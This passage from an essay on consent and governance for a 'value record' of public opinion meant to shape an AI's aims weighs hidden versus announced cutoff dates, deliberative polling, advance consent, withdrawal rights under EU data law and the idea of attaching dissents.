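American research rules would do little to protect people who wrote old texts. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person, and it exempts research that reuses publicly available information. The EDPB draft is stricter and requires an organisation that wants to reuse its data for research to tell people early enough for them to consider the effect and raise an objection. If it can't reach them individually, it should give the information in an advertisement or on a website.

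Such notice would not weaken a retroactive date's protection against campaigns, because the evidence would already exist. Its drawback is that some people will refuse. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains that supply AI training data, shows how quickly this can happen. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions on crawlers put about 5 percent of the text in C4, a large collection of web text, off limits. Among the most actively maintained and important sources, the share was 28 percent or more. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the collection.

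Refusals have continued since then. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, said in July 2025 that more than a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. It also began asking new customers whether to allow them. The local newspapers that now block the Internet Archive are part of the same trend.

This is good evidence that people give less permission once they know how their material will be used, but site owners made most of these decisions, and many of them wanted payment. The people who wrote the posts might have chosen differently. Crawler restrictions also apply only to future copying, so designers could respect every one of them and still use a 2019 copy of a site whose owner now forbids copying. A retroactive date is attractive partly because the older copies are fuller, but using them means overriding later refusals.

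### Being bound, and having time to think

Even if everyone in the record gave perfect consent, their consent would not cover the other people the record binds. Anthropic's American survey left out more than 99.9 percent of the country, and a record with a 2019 cutoff would bind people born after that date. Research consent is meant to protect a study's participants, so authority over everyone else has to come from politics, through the kind of public justification that a hidden date already needs.

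Notice matters here too, because it gives people time to think, and a hidden date may remove some considered opinion along with the gaming.

Deliberative polling relies on notice. The method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, works as follows:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the population.
2. They invite the sample to a meeting and give participants balanced briefing material.
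3. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with moderators and put questions to experts from opposing sides.
4. They answer the original survey again.

In 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues found large shifts in opinion that brought the parties closer together, compared with a control group that did not attend. A surprise call the week before would have recorded the participants' earlier, more divided opinions. People disagree about which set belongs in a value record. The opinions after the meeting were better informed, but almost nobody outside it shared them, and whoever writes the briefing material gains influence over the result.

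The participants needed to know the questions and have time to discuss them, but they did not need to know when a record would close. Designers could therefore publish the questions, the purpose and the window well in advance and hide only the date. In the earlier model, a view that someone has thought through should have high persistence, so they will usually still hold it whenever the record closes.

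A hidden date removes the push that a deadline gives. In a 2010 study, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people certificates for coffee and cake at a café. Of those with three weeks to use them, 31 percent did so, compared with 6 percent of those with two months. People facing a two-year window might put off thinking about an AI's aims in the same way. A hidden date would also hurt organisations that decide slowly. The Catholic Church's worldwide consultation on its governance ran from 2021 to 2024, and a similar effort could easily miss the cutoff.

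Announcing the start of the window a year or more ahead would give everyone a firm date to be ready by. Campaign organisers could prepare too, but they would not know when to run a short campaign. This seems a better compromise than publishing the cutoff date, although it can't help people respond to an argument that first appears late in the window.

Actual deliberations are harder to hold under a hidden date. If designers divided 504 participants into 24 monthly groups and counted only one, 21 people would settle the result, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. An open average of all 24 groups would use everyone's answers, so it suits deliberation much better.

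### Agreeing in advance not to know

People can consent to having information withheld from them. The Common Rule exempts certain harmless experiments that deceive participants from most of its requirements, but only if participants are told beforehand that they will be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it, and agree to take part. Respondents to a value record would have to accept less secrecy, because its designers could state the purpose openly. Respondents could agree to these terms: "My answers may help set an AI's aims. The record closes on an undisclosed date in 2028 or 2029."

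European hospitals may use a similar arrangement. In an example from the EDPB's draft, patients let hospitals collect their treatment data over five years for research projects not yet planned. The hospitals name the medical fields, publish each new project and have an ethics committee review it. The draft does not accept consent to "scientific research" in general, so a vague request to study people's values would probably fail too.

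Advance consent works well for secret and randomized dates, and for a panel whose members agree to unannounced questions. It leaves out people who distrust the project, which would bias the record. Advance consent isn't possible for a retroactive date, because the designers can only ask living authors after announcing the date, when organisers can campaign for people to refuse.

### How withdrawal reopens the record

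A right to withdraw seems a natural remedy for people who learn too late how their answers will count. In the EU, people can withdraw their consent at any time. Work that researchers have already done remains lawful, but they must delete or anonymise the personal data unless they have another legal basis for keeping it.

Suppose 1,000 people answered a yes-or-no question, with 480 in favour and 520 against. Before the cutoff, a movement in favour would have had to convert 21 opponents to win. After the designers reveal the result, it can win by persuading 41 opponents to withdraw. Each withdrawal changes the margin half as much as a conversion, but the movement now knows which questions are close. It also no longer has to guess a hidden date, so a secret, randomized or retroactive cutoff doesn't protect the record.

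If the AI uses average ratings, a movement can raise a criterion's average by getting its own lukewarm supporters to withdraw their ratings. If 1,000 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, and 200 who gave it a 5 withdraw, the average rises to 6.25, although nobody has changed their mind. A government could also order its citizens to withdraw answers it disliked.

Data-protection law is poorly suited to stopping coordinated erasure requests from changing the result. Researchers can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research, but they must assess each request individually. The EDPB draft makes refusal harder to justify when the sample is large, because removing one person's data does little harm. Thousands of requests could therefore each look harmless but together change the result.

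The draft does include a refusal involving records similar to a sealed archive. Researchers studying a piece of software store its history in a hash tree, and a developer who has changed his first name asks them to delete an entry containing the old one. They may refuse because the study has to show who was involved at each point. The compilers of a value record could often grant such a request without breaking the seal. They would delete the document but keep its hash, so every other document would still match the published root.

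The designers could make strategic withdrawal harder by requiring anyone who withdraws one answer to withdraw them all. They could also close the withdrawal period before revealing any results, although respondents could still learn from ordinary polls which questions were likely to be close.

When someone withdraws, the designers can go further and anonymise the answers, removing everything that links them to the person but keeping them in the totals. This protects the person's privacy without changing the result. It works for ratings but works badly for diaries and long interviews, which can identify a person even without a name. It also doesn't satisfy people who most want to stop their views from helping to govern others. The designers can't remove those views after the cutoff without letting later opinions change the record.

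### A right to dissent

People could leave answers in place and add a dissent that stays beside them. Similarly, American law lets consumers who dispute an entry in their credit file attach a short statement. Lenders may read the statement, but it generally doesn't affect credit scores.

An AI could ignore dissents in the same way, but people would then have the satisfaction of objecting without any influence. If the AI gave the dissents weight, they would become evidence from after the cutoff, and organisers would start collecting them. A middle course is to send dissents to human reviewers who can reopen the record. The reviewers could judge the arguments and disregard the number of signatures. Organisers would then gain little by recruiting signatories, but the reviewers would have considerable power over which objections succeeded.
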